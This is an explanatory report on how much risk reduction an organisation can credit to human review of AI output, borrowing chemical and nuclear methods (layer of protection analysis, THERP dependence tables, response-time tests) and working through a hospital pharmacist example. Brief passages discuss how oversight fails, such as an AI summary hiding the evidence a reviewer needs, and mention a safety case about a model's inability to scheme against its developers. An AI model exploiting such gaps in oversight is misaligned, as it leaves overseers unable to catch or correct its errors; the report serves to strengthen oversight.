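# Counting Human Intervention as a Safety Barrier in AI Deployment: Documentation and Readiness Standards

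## What it means to count a person as a safety barrier

A hospital uses an AI system to propose medication orders. The system reads a patient's record and suggests a drug, a dose and a schedule, and a pharmacist approves or rejects each suggestion before anyone dispenses it. The hospital argues that this is safe enough because the pharmacist will catch the system's mistakes. Safety engineers in high-hazard industries such as chemicals would call an intervention like the pharmacist's a barrier, and the risk reduction they claim for it a credit. Other organisations that deploy AI systems reason the same way about scans, job applications and software agents, but Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that proposals for human oversight typically leave open what the oversight should entail.

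Singapore's National University Health System is similar to the hospital in the example. Lianhe Zaobao's *医院用AI简化药务流程 药剂师可专注高值照护*, a newspaper report of October 2026, describes an AI platform for its pharmacists. They spend about 310 hours a week verifying inpatient orders, about 190 on prescription review and advice, and more than 350 on reconciling medicines at admission and discharge. Pharmacists told the newspaper that the platform's results are for reference only and that they make the final judgment. This establishes who decides, but not how many wrong suggestions the pharmacists catch. That number is worth measuring because the platform is meant to free their time for other care.

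### Presence, responsibility and credit

Someone who says that a human "checks" the medication system may mean only that a pharmacist is on shift and every order appears on her screen. They may also mean that she is responsible, so her name goes on the order and she answers for any harm to the patient. The statement counts as credit only if it means that her review lowers the risk by a stated amount, for instance by stopping at least nine in ten wrong orders before they reach a patient.

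Any of the three can easily be present without the others, because people serve many roles in automated processes. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists correcting errors as one role, along with justifying the decision, protecting the dignity of the person it affects, carrying accountability, adding friction, and being a "warm body". A pharmacist could fully perform the accountability role without catching any errors.

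Making a person responsible for a system can get in the way of safety. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a faulty system and so helps to keep it in service. Gaube and colleagues also warn that some oversight structures make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer is formally in place but lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to contest anything. A signed review from such a person is weak evidence that the organisation could have stopped a harmful outcome.

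Credit requires a number, or at least an order of magnitude. Engineers usually use the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a barrier fails when it is needed. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, a 2010 conference paper, equates one credit with a probability of 0.1, or one failure in ten demands. (LOPA, layer of protection analysis, is the chemical industry's method for adding up such barriers.) For the pharmacist, a demand is a wrong order on her screen. Correct orders are not demands, so a log of 50,000 approvals does not show her catch rate, the share of wrong orders she detects and stops, which could be anywhere from zero to 100 per cent.

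### Barriers, initiating events and safety cases

Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, found no common terminology across industries and defined barriers broadly as physical or non-physical means planned to prevent, control or mitigate undesired events or accidents. A nurse who happens to notice an odd-looking pill has prevented harm, but she is not a barrier in this sense. Nobody planned for her to check the pill, so a safety argument cannot rely on her doing so.

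*Approach for evaluating human safety barriers* (2009), from INERIS, the French state institute for industrial risk, defines a human barrier as an activity that opposes the chain of events leading to an accident. This excludes ordinary production work, such as loading a chemical into a reactor. For AI systems, a human barrier can usefully be defined in the same way, as a defined human action, such as rejecting an output or stopping a system, that serves to prevent or limit a specific harm. The barrier is the action rather than the person. In the hospital, it consists of rejecting wrong orders and doesn't include approving right ones, which is production work.

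The chain begins with an initiating event, the fault or error that starts the path to harm. In the example, the AI system might propose ten times the correct dose. The Process Improvement Institute (2011), an American safety consultancy, notes that a person can be the initiating event or can serve as an independent protection layer, a barrier that can stop an accident by itself, whatever caused it and whether or not the other barriers work. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, do not count an operator as a protection layer when that operator's own error began the sequence, because the fatigue, distraction or bad instructions behind the error may well persist. If the pharmacist typed in the wrong body weight and the system calculated the dose from it, her review of that dose would not count as a protection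 layer.

Britain's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors reserves the word "barrier" for a control that could prevent the harm on its own, in the conditions likely to exist at the time (McLeod and Randle, 2017, *The CIEHF White Paper on Human Factors in Barrier Management*). Its white paper classes operator competence and good communications as "safeguards", which support a barrier but should not be relied on as the main control. The paper also requires an organisation to call a barrier a safeguard if it will not commit the time and resources to assure it.

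These claims belong in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AI developers have begun to write safety cases. One is Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the ability to scheme against its developers. External reviewers objected that it relied on human oversight without specifying in operational terms what that oversight consisted of, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

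### Three forms of human barrier

The usual phrase, "human in the loop", does not help much with the specifying. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three separate traditions: aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential acts; and machine learning, where the person supplies data for further training. The training role is no barrier to the error at hand. What remains comes in three forms: approval before an action, monitoring with the power to stop, and response after an alarm. In all of them the person has to notice, judge, decide and act, and a failure at any step defeats the barrier. (INERIS works with three sub-tasks, detection, diagnosis and action. The process in *Keeping an Eye on AI* separates out the decision, which is worth doing, since a person can know that something is wrong and still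 not dare to stop it.)

The pharmacist approves orders. INERIS calls such actions verification barriers and gives the example of checking a pipe's seal before use. The process stops until she responds, so she cannot miss that a decision is due, but she can miss that this order is wrong when the forty before it were right. To catch the error, she has to check the order against something other than the system's own account, such as the patient's kidney function or allergies. She then has to decide to refuse an order that looks finished, and her refusal has to reach the dispensary. A person can only catch errors in what they are shown. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), for example, describes a user who approves an AI agent's high-level plan and so has no chance of catching an error in the details of a single command. If the agent has already done something irreversible before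 it asks for approval, the request only notifies the user and gives no control.

Under monitoring, the system acts without waiting for a person's approval. Suppose the orders go straight to an automatic dispensing cabinet while the pharmacist watches them scroll past, with a button that holds any one of them. She has to be looking at the right moment and act in time. The time available runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to the point at which intervention can no longer prevent the harm. The time required covers noticing, deciding, acting and waiting for the action to take effect. If the time required exceeds the time available, she can't prevent the harm, however skilled she is. She also needs some way to tell a bad order from a merely unusual one, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) requires for this kind of monitoring in general.

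When a barrier includes an alarm, a device detects the problem and a person responds. McLeod and Randle reproduce a performance standard for a crane driver responding to an overload alarm. The driver should detect and understand the alarm within one second of its sounding and be capable of stopping the crane within three. The driver must also be able to tell, before taking a load, that the alarm is not working. The driver has no discretion over whether to stop and uses judgment only to decide how to bring the load down safely. Bridges and colleagues value the human responder for nearly the opposite reason, which is that a person can diagnose a false alarm and prevent a needless plant shutdown. Both positions make sense, but they require different actions and different training, and a deployer who writes "staff respond to alerts" has not chosen between them.

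These forms map only roughly onto the common labels. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a person in the loop as approving each decision, on the loop as monitoring and stepping in on exceptions, and over the loop as setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance. Approval is in the loop, and monitoring and alarm response are on it. Someone over the loop sees individual harm too late to be a barrier against it, though their review may prevent similar harm later. Under the agreement for a Utah pilot programme, described in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*, a physician oversees the first 250 prescription renewals by an AI system, which then renews prescriptions for 192 common drugs without human review of the individual decisions. After those first 250, no person can be counted as a barrier to an individual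 wrong renewal.

### When oversight is effective

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using the system for a specific task. This definition fits all of these arrangements. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. Effectiveness is judged by the "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms" from the system's operation. "Deliberate" means someone has assigned people to the role and trained them for it.

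Their radiology example shows the whole sequence. An AI tool analyses head scans for bleeding. A radiologist notices that the tool has missed a bleed, judges this a risk to the patient, decides to override the tool and changes the report. A clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many scans, and a governance committee may restrict the tool to certain patients. Oversight is often shared like this, and one person may hold two roles, as the radiologist does by both using and overseeing the tool.

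The definition ties effectiveness to outcomes, as a claim of credit must eventually do, but it sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". It also covers achievements of very different difficulty. Gaube and colleagues rank three: taking over when the system fails or reaches its limits, detecting its errors, and reaching a joint performance better than either human or machine alone. The pharmacist's barrier is error detection. The most demanding level also accounts for the harm people do by overriding correct outputs. A catch rate doesn't measure that harm, so a pharmacist who rejected every order would have a perfect catch rate.

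Some authors doubt that approving each output is oversight. Baum and Laux's *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, who is a necessary link in producing the decision, from an overseer, who stands outside the normal chain and can correct it without taking part in every case. Clicking "approve" without judgment does not make someone an overseer. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts the distinction and says that a gate people pass routinely provides no oversight. INERIS, by contrast, counts checks before an action as verification barriers. The disagreement need not affect credit much, because both sides can accept that the pharmacist protects patients to the extent that she refuses wrong orders, and that making her approval compulsory does not show how often she does so.

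### What the person can change

Chiodo and colleagues classify arrangements by how far a person's intervention can affect the result, rather than by how often the person intervenes. They borrow the oracle machine from computability theory, a program that pauses at certain points, sends a question to an outside source (the oracle) and continues with the answer. Here the AI system and its workflow are the program, and the human is the oracle. A question is "real" only if the computation can branch there and more than one final output remains possible afterwards. An emergency stop, which ends the run with no output, does not count as one of those outputs.

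An arrangement is "trivial monitoring" if the program asks the human no real questions, so the output does not depend on the human, who can only let it through or halt it. It is "endpoint action" (formally, a many-one reduction) if the program asks exactly one question and the answer becomes the output. It is "involved interaction" (a Turing reduction) if the program asks more than one question, with no limit set in advance. With a route planner, for example, a driver who can only take or ignore a single route is doing trivial monitoring, while one who chooses among options such as the fastest or most fuel-efficient route is performing endpoint action. In involved interaction, the driver might say "I want to visit my sibling", answer a series of questions and end up with advice to take the train.

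Under this scheme, a pharmacist who can only approve or reject an order is a trivial monitor. The label is unfortunate because "trivial" describes her effect on the computation, and Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the power to halt may be crucial for safety. Her rejection can stop a tenfold overdose but can't supply the right dose, so a patient who needs the drug goes without it until somebody writes a new order. The same rejection might count as a barrier against overdose but not against missed treatment, which is why the definition of a human barrier names a specific harm. If she can choose among several doses, the arrangement becomes endpoint action. If she can question the system about the patient's kidneys, have it revise the order, and question it again, the arrangement becomes involved interaction.

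Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, because the person gets more chances to spot a problem before the final output. They concede that it is also less predictable and fails in more complicated ways. They argue from the structure of the interaction and give no data on how often people catch problems. Structure can be a poor guide to what people can do. By their own arithmetic, twenty yes-or-no questions in a row are computationally equivalent to one choice among 2^20 options, just over a million, which no human could manage. The class of a system is also hard to verify from outside, because a developer can build one that asks the person an important question and then ignores the answer. Chiodo and colleagues note that it is fairly easy to show that a human is in the loop, but much harder to show how much the system will really require of that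 person.

### Three answers to the credit question

Even if the hospital has written down the action, the harm and what the pharmacist can change, it still has to decide how much credit to take for her intervention as a safety barrier. Bridges and colleagues would treat her like equipment. They argue that instruments fail too, so a company should qualify a human response through design, training and testing, and then count it.

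A deployer may also rely on human oversight because the law demands it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) stresses that this means being able to override the system, not merely being present.

A strict standard gives a person no credit as a safety barrier until someone has demonstrated that person's performance. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* proposes replacing nominal human-in-the-loop claims with explicit tests of reviewing power. According to the Process Improvement Institute, some chemical companies give human protection layers no credit at all, partly because human error rates are so hard to measure.

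## How a safety analysis calculates credit for a human action

Chemical engineers would answer the hospital's question with layer of protection analysis. An analyst takes one path to harm and estimates how many times a year its initiating event happens. The analyst then lists the barriers along the path, which the method calls layers. Multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by each layer's probability of failure on demand gives the frequency of harm:

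frequency of harm = frequency of the initiating event × failure probability of layer 1 × failure probability of layer 2, and so on

The company compares the result with a target frequency that it chose in advance. If the result is too high, the company has to add or improve a layer.

Engineers often work backwards from the event rate they can tolerate to find how reliable a missing layer must be. In *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, Rajeshkumar (2026) gives the example of an operator who wrongly closes the valve that feeds a tank about once in ten years. An alarm warns of the low level, and the response to it fails one time in ten. That leaves 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 events a year. The company tolerates only 0.001, so the automatic trip that protects the pump may fail at most one time in ten. Rajeshkumar's criteria require that the person who answers the alarm not be the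 person who made the error, yet the example mentions only "the operator". If the same operator closes the valve and answers the alarm, the alarm earns no credit and the trip may fail at most one time in a hundred.

### The medication example in numbers

The same calculation works for the hospital, shown here with invented figures. Suppose the AI system makes 40 harmful proposals a year. An automatic dose check runs before the pharmacist sees them and misses one in ten, so four a year reach her. The hospital will tolerate 0.5 harmful orders a year reaching a patient, or one every two years.

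If the hospital gives the pharmacist no credit, it calculates that four harmful orders a year will get through. If it gives her a failure probability of 0.1, the figure falls to 0.4, which meets the target of at most 0.5. But if she actually catches only 60 per cent of the wrong orders that reach her, her failure probability is 0.4 and 1.6 harmful orders a year get through, four times the hospital's estimate and more than three times its target. To meet the target, she can miss at most 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.125 of the wrong orders, so she must catch at least 87.5 per cent of them.

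The whole safety argument depends on the 0.1 figure, and the hospital can enter it in a spreadsheet without having watched the pharmacist catch an error. The method therefore attaches conditions to the figure.

### The tests for a human layer

Bridges and colleagues take their conditions from the 2015 guidelines of the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American chemical engineering organisation. The human layer must be independent, meaning that no single failure can disable both it and another layer. The layer includes everything the person needs to act. An alarm that appears on a plant's ordinary control system is not independent of that system, so a company that counts the control system as one layer generally cannot count the alarm response as another. In the hospital, if the pharmacist works in the same software that runs the dose check, one crash can disable both.

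The layer must also be able to stop the particular harm. Bridges and colleagues ask whether the response is valid in the plant's current mode of operation, such as startup or shutdown, and whether the operator is strong enough to close the valve. For the pharmacist, the equivalent questions are whether the response is still valid on a night shift with different staffing, and whether she has the authority and software permissions to refuse an order. She must also be fast enough. The site must have data to support the failure probability it claims, usually from drills, and somebody must audit those data, typically after one year and then every five years.

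Chambers (2016), an engineer at the laboratory of Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), expects a complete layer to cover "detect – think – do". In *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, he reports that companies' claims often consider only the detecting.

A human layer that passes is usually assigned a failure probability of 0.1. Rajeshkumar allows a lower figure only where a human reliability analysis supports it. Bridges and colleagues keep to 0.1 because, even with excellent control of working conditions, people at best fail to diagnose and respond to a critical alarm about one time in ten, or slightly less often. They assign much lower probabilities to some mechanical devices. A captive key, which a worker can remove only when a valve is in the safe position, gets 0.01, and a pipe elbow that can physically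 connect to only one line at a time gets 0.001. A hospital that needs its last layer to reduce risk by more than a factor of ten should look for a similar device, such as a cabinet that cannot release a tenfold dose.

### When the pharmacist reads the AI's own summary

Multiplying the failure probabilities is correct only if the layers fail independently, and human review of AI output can easily break this condition. Suppose the AI system overlooks a penicillin allergy in the patient's notes and proposes a penicillin. It also writes a summary of the record to save the pharmacist time, and the summary leaves out the allergy too. The pharmacist carefully compares the order with the summary and finds them consistent. She had no chance of catching the error, because the failure that produced the wrong order also removed the evidence against it.

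Suppose that a third of the four harmful orders come with a summary that hides the mistake. She catches none of these and nine in ten of the others. Her overall failure probability is 1/3 + (2/3 × 0.1) = 0.4, which corresponds to the earlier catch rate of 60 per cent and lets through 1.6 harmful orders a year. A test in which she worked from full patient records would have given a catch rate of 90 per cent and would not have revealed the problem.

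Layers can also miss the same errors without sharing any equipment. Suppose 36 of the 40 harmful proposals are wrong doses and the other four are the wrong drug at a normal dose. The dose check stops all 36 wrong doses and none of the wrong drugs. A pharmacist who reviewed all 40 and had the same weakness would also catch only the 36 wrong doses. Measured separately, each layer has a failure probability of 0.1, and multiplying the two gives 0.4 harmful orders a year. The true number is four, because she misses the same orders that get past the check. The hospital needs her catch rate on the harmful orders that the earlier layers let through.

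### Adding a second pharmacist

One remedy is to have another pharmacist check each order. If each fails one time in ten, both will fail together one time in a hundred only if their failures are independent, which is rare for two colleagues in the same room. Human reliability analysts have had formulas for this dependence since 1983, when Swain and Guttmann published their handbook for nuclear power plants. The handbook's method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), assigns one of five levels of dependence to a pair of actions and then raises the failure probability of the later one.

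*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reprints the five formulas. Each gives the probability that the second person fails given that the first has failed, where k is the probability that the second person fails when working independently. The last three columns apply the formulas to two pharmacists with k = 0.1 and four harmful orders a year.

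| Dependence | Formula | Second fails after first has failed | Both fail | Harmful orders a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.04 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.23 | 0.023 | 0.09 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.55 | 0.055 | 0.22 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.40 |

All the formulas have the same structure as the calculation for the AI's summary. In some fraction of cases the second person is certain to repeat the first person's failure, and otherwise fails with the ordinary probability k. The fraction is 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. Under high dependence, the second pharmacist reduces the number of harmful orders by slightly less than half, whereas a calculation that assumes independence gives a tenfold reduction.

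Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, a companion to the handbook, say there are no "cut-and-dried rules" for choosing the level of dependence. They suggest first deciding whether the situation is much closer to zero or to complete dependence, and choosing the moderate level if neither is clearly true. Alternatively, the analyst can estimate how often one person would catch the other's errors. In their example, two operators handle a leak of reactor coolant, and one of them spends most of the time on the telephone directing a junior colleague. Bell and Swain judge that this operator would still catch about half of the other's errors, so they assign high dependence. The probability that the senior operator forgets to order a set of tasks and nobody corrects the omission then falls from 0.02 to 0.01, whereas it would fall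 to 0.0004 if the two operators were independent.

Yang and Park point out that the handbook gave no documented technical basis for these fractions and recommended revising them when data became available. They add that analysts have used them unchanged for four decades. Their own preliminary data come from students running a startup on a nuclear plant simulator. For eight pairs of actions, the estimated dependence ranged from about 20 to 100 per cent. Each estimate rests on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and the pairs are successive actions by one person, so we can't infer from them what two pharmacists would do. But the wide range is a good reason not to treat "high dependence, 50 per cent" as a measurement.

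The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has developed a newer model of how the failure of a first action changes the context for the next. This is helpful for thinking about a second check. Once the first pharmacist approves a wrong order, her colleague sees an order that a trusted professional has already accepted, rather than a machine's proposal. Hiding the first decision and giving the second pharmacist the original record instead of the summary would remove two likely sources of dependence. The hospital would still have to show that the two pharmacists fail independently.

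### The time test

Bridges and colleagues test whether a person can act soon enough with a simple sum:

detection time + decision time + response time ≤ time allowed

Detection time, which is easy to underestimate, runs from the moment the process crosses its limit until somebody notices. If operators find a problem on rounds they make every four hours, the analyst has to allow at least four hours. Bridges and colleagues ask at least two senior operators and a process engineer to estimate the response time, assuming that the diagnosis was correct.

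Some safety analyses fix the decision time in advance because analysts' estimates of it varied. They allow the operator five minutes when the signal is clear and the process is simple, and ten when the process is complex and the operator has to work out the cause. Both values assume that someone is always near the alarm and has a decision aid such as a troubleshooting guide. The ten-minute value comes from Swain's work on nuclear control rooms, which estimated that operators had a 90 per cent chance of a correct diagnosis within ten minutes and a 99 per cent chance within forty.

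The allowed time should also be shorter than the time available. Bridges and colleagues usually want it to be no more than half of the period before the process becomes unsafe. They also want more than ten minutes for troubleshooting in the plant and more than five for troubleshooting from the control room alone. In another passage they define the allowed time as running up to the point of no return, which would leave no margin, so a cautious analyst will use the half limit. Rajeshkumar gives 10 to 15 minutes as the norm for an operator's response and considers manual action infeasible if only ten seconds are available.

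In the example of the pharmacist with the hold button and the automatic dispensing cabinet, suppose a nurse gives the drug 30 minutes after the order arrives and the pharmacist checks the list every 20 minutes. She may take 20 minutes to detect a problem and five to decide what to do, and the hold takes one more to take effect. The total of 26 minutes is under the 30 available but well over the 15 that the margin permits, so her monitoring gets no credit. An alert that reached her within a minute would cut the total to seven minutes. A faster alert doesn't help if the harm follows within seconds, as it can when a software agent deletes files.

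When a reviewer must approve each order before it is carried out, the order waits for her, but her workload still limits her time. If 60 orders arrive per hour, she has one minute for each, regardless of how much time the patient's condition allows.

The evidence an analyst must produce also depends on how much time the operator has. Bridges and colleagues let an analyst accept a failure probability of 0.1 on expert judgment alone if the operator has at least 15 minutes, the response has explicit criteria and instructions, it doesn't involve several people, and it gives feedback on whether it worked. A pharmacist with a minute per order doesn't meet the first condition, so the hospital has to calculate or measure her failure probability.

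### Multipliers and practice

The calculation starts from an error probability of 0.0008, the lowest the method allows, which applies to something a person does several times a day. The analyst then adjusts this figure for working conditions and practice. Most of the multipliers for working conditions increase it. Inadequate time makes failure certain, and barely adequate time multiplies the error probability by 10. Low experience also multiplies it by 10, a working day of 12 hours or more by 5, and high stress and unclear labels by 2 each. A few conditions reduce it, such as an obvious diagnosis, which multiplies it by 0.2.

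The adjustment for practice depends on n, the number of times a year that the same person responds to this alarm, in drills and real events together:

practice factor = (250 / n)^0.6 + 0.4 × (n / 1000)^2

The 2026 paper lists the multipliers and the formula without explaining how to combine them. An earlier version of the same work, *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017), includes a completed example that multiplies everything together. A slightly tired operator (2) in a plant without communication rules (3) gets a combined penalty of 6. Two practices a year contribute a factor of 16.5, and 6 × 16.5 × 0.0008 comes to 0.079. This is below 0.1, so the response qualifies, and the analyst enters 0.1. The printed formula actually gives 18.1 for two practices, which would make the result 0.087, and the response would still qualify. With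 only one practice a year, the result would be 0.13 and the operator would lose the credit.

For the hospital, suppose that four pharmacists share the work, so that each meets about one of the four harmful orders a year. The practice factor for n = 1 is 27.5. With every other condition at its nominal value, the failure probability is 27.5 × 0.0008, or about 0.022. The action keeps its credit only if the combined penalty from the other conditions is no more than about 4.5. The method assigns a multiplier of 5 to a boring task that demands full attention for more than 45 minutes, which fairly describes reading through correct orders in search of a rare wrong one. This penalty raises the failure probability to 0.11, which is too high for credit. A second practice each year, perhaps with a planted error, would lower it to 0.07 and restore the credit.

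The failure probability depends heavily on what the hospital counts as practice. Bridges and colleagues count responses to the alarm, which for a pharmacist means responses to wrong orders. If the hospital instead counted every order she reviews, say 20,000 a year, the second term of the formula would dominate and produce a practice factor of 160. Her failure probability would then be 0.13 instead of 0.022, even though her work was the same. The formula is meant for occasional responses to a deviation and can't sensibly describe continuous review.

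Multiplying penalties can give impossible results even for chemical plants. The 2026 paper marks three of its penalties as normal for the process industry: 20 for procedures that are at most 75 per cent accurate, 2 for slight fatigue, and 3 for the lack of a communication standard. Their product is 120. At one practice a year, the calculated failure probability is 2.6, but no probability can exceed 1. The communication penalty applies to responses that people have to coordinate, but without it the result is still 0.88. One lesson is that an ordinary plant has to repair its procedures before it can claim any credit, and Bridges and colleagues would probably agree. Another is that penalties can overlap, since bad procedures also make a task more complex and more stressful. *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method*, which describes the nuclear method from which the multipliers largely derive,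 includes an adjustment to reduce this double counting, but the steps that Bridges and colleagues set out do not.

All three authors are consultants in this field. Their firm holds the copyright in the method and modified the original multipliers partly using internal data. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but a hospital that uses them is relying on the experience of people who help companies qualify human layers. The calculation takes a trained specialist about 15 minutes, roughly as long as a drill, and to their credit, the authors think the drill is probably the better use of the time.

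### Objections from regulators and from the data

The whole calculation depends on the independence of an operator and the operator's tasks, which Chambers calls "problematic" to implement and demonstrate. He was one of the officials who assessed every layer of protection analysis that Britain's bulk fuel storage companies produced after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot. A joint group of industry and regulators had suggested the method for deciding how reliable the depots' protective systems needed to be, according to HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*. The operator at such a depot works out how much room a tank has, lines up the valves, watches the tank fill and stops the flow. The same person is also supposed to guard against failures in that process by checking the levels and responding to the alarms.

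According to Chambers, HSE would refuse credit for an operator's response if the operator has to trigger equipment that belongs to another layer, depends on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm, or has other demands on their time. The second condition applies to a pharmacist who reads the AI's summary, and the third applies to nearly every pharmacist. Chambers does not rule out human layers, and British guidance recognises an "operator crosscheck" as a layer if it is independent and effective and leaves auditable records. But he found that companies rarely did the task analysis that would support their numbers, and that analysts working at a desk made wrong assumptions about what operators do. He also warns that estimating the numbers can distract engineers from looking for barriers against the errors they have identified.

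The error rates are also a weak point. Bell and Swain acknowledge a "dearth" of recorded data on human error. Most of the handbook's estimates are extrapolated to nuclear plants from similar tasks elsewhere, and its uncertainty ranges come from judgment rather than statistics. Most of the estimates also concern rule-based actions, such as selecting the right switch or following a written step. Bell and Swain had relatively little data on errors of interpretation and decision, which are the errors a person makes when judging whether a plausible AI output is wrong. Someone who applies these rates to a pharmacist is extrapolating again, from emergency responses in a control room to routine reading at a desk. Experiments on people who check automated output would provide better evidence.

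Bridges and colleagues, who support the method, put any response that requires diagnosing a novel fault "beyond LOPA", so it cannot earn credit as a layer. This restricts a plant only modestly, because engineers have usually listed the faults that matter and written a guide for each. An AI system can go wrong in ways that nobody has listed. The hospital can train pharmacists to look for a tenfold dose or a missed allergy, but not for an error it has never imagined. If one of the four surviving orders each year contains an unlisted error, the hospital can claim no credit for that order and at best a factor of 0.1 for the other three. The total is then 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 harmful orders a year, well above the target, even if the pharmacists perform as well as the method allows.

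### Why not refuse all credit?

Despite these objections, the chemical industry's guidelines of 2001 and 2015 both permit human layers and set criteria for them. Bridges and colleagues think that companies that give people no credit at all are too conservative, and they attribute some of the reluctance to prejudice. In one of their examples, an operator has more than an hour after a low-level alarm to switch to another storage tank. They recommend a written guide and that each operator practise the response once a year, and under these conditions they would accept it as a layer. A safety analysis seems to gain nothing by giving this operator no credit.

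Zero credit also distorts decisions. With zero credit, the hospital's calculation gives four harmful orders a year whether or not a pharmacist is on duty, so the analysis would show no loss of safety if the hospital removed her. Yet even at a 60 per cent catch rate she stops 2.4 harmful orders a year. Layer of protection analysis gives no credit for a failure probability above 0.1, but the arithmetic works for higher values too. If the hospital has measured her failure probability of 0.4, it can report an estimate of 1.6 harmful orders a year, without calling her an independent protection layer, and look for another check to close the gap. That check would have to stop about seven in ten of the orders she misses.

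If the hospital has not measured how often the pharmacist misses a wrong order, it can still test how much that uncertainty affects the result. Bell and Swain recommend running an uncertain analysis with a favourable and an unfavourable set of values. If the outcomes differ little, the analyst can keep the more cautious set. If they differ considerably, the analyst should get better data. For the pharmacist, a failure probability of 0.1 gives 0.4 harmful orders a year, and a probability of 0.4 gives 1.6. Because the target of 0.5 lies between these results, the hospital has to measure how many wrong orders she catches.

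## What chemical and nuclear plants must show before claiming credit

Bridges and colleagues set out five steps for a chemical plant to claim credit for a human response: choose the response, confirm that it qualifies as a protection layer, write a guide for it, train everyone who may have to carry it out, and then validate how often they succeed. American nuclear plants face similar demands. A long dispute over fires led their regulator to specify in unusual detail what it expects of a person who replaces a physical safeguard.

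### Five steps in a chemical plant

A plant first decides which alarms, readings and sample results need a human response, and why a person would respond better than an automatic device. Bridges and colleagues find that many companies struggle with this, partly because they don't trust their own hazard teams to make the decision, although industry guidelines leave it to those teams. A hospital would have to ask why a pharmacist, rather than a hard limit in the software, should stop a tenfold overdose. The hard limit is probably better for that error, and the pharmacist's attention is better spent on errors that need judgment, such as a drug that is wrong for a particular patient.

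The plant then tests the response for independence, capability and speed. In the consultants' example of the operator who has to switch storage tanks, the plant cannot claim credit for the ordinary level gauge and its alarm, because the operator's use of that gauge is part of the cause. This is true even though government rules require a yearly inspection. The plant can claim credit for a separate alarm from the safety system's own transmitters. The example does not specify that a different operator must answer this alarm, so an analyst who copies the example should add that requirement.

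The plant next needs a troubleshooting guide that covers the immediate action, how to decide whether the alarm is real, how to find and fix the cause, and how to repair or bypass the problem. Much of this can come from the plant's hazard study. For example, if the study lists an open bypass valve as a cause, the guide should include checking that the bypass is tightly closed. Operators start using the guide at an action limit, which the plant sets short of the absolute safety limit to leave time to act. Many companies now build these guides into the control system, where an operator can open the right page with one click.

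A guide for the pharmacist might cover an alert about a tenfold dose. She would hold the order, check the patient's weight and the units, trace the wrong value to its source, and get a corrected order from the prescriber. If she doesn't trace the value, the same wrong weight will make the next order wrong.

Training must reach every operator on every shift who might need to respond, including the easily forgotten backups who fill in during illness, training and holidays. If a hospital trains its four regular pharmacists but brings in an untrained agency pharmacist for a week, it can't claim credit for the barrier on that pharmacist's shifts.

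The last step is validation. Bridges and colleagues rank the evidence from weakest to strongest as expert judgment, generic industry data, model predictions, and data from the site itself, usually from drills. Near-miss reports can also supply site data, but Bridges and colleagues think a site probably needs more than 15 recorded near misses for each actual loss before the reports are enough on their own. They rightly reject some organisations' belief that having a procedure and a training programme justifies claiming a failure probability of 0.1, since no engineer would accept a pump's reliability based on its manual. Auditors later check whether the procedures, training and test data still support the claimed probability.

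### How operators came to stand in for fire barriers

In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged the cables of redundant sets of shutdown equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded in 1980 with rules for plants where such sets share a fire area. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) describes this history. Plants could separate the sets with a three-hour fire barrier, or with a one-hour barrier plus fire detectors and automatic suppression. They could also place the sets more than 20 feet apart, with nothing combustible between them, and add detectors and automatic suppression.

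In the early 1990s, a widely used barrier material called Thermo-Lag was found not to resist fire for the required time. The NRC told plants to upgrade it or comply in some other way. Several years later, inspectors found that some plants had done neither. They relied instead on operators leaving the control room during a fire to work the equipment by hand, and had not asked the NRC to approve this. In 2002 an industry representative told the NRC that many plants did the same, based on their understanding of past practice and existing guidance.

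An organisation that deploys AI can easily repeat this history. When an automatic filter proves weaker than its supplier promised, a manager might add "human review" to make up the difference without asking whether a person can do the filter's job.

The NRC proposed adding criteria for manual actions to its regulations. Industry complained that the criteria were hard to apply, while campaigners objected that manual actions would replace physical protection. The campaigners' description was fairly accurate. NRC staff acknowledged that operators would replace barriers, distance and automatic suppression, which are all relatively reliable, and concluded that the human actions must be reliable too.

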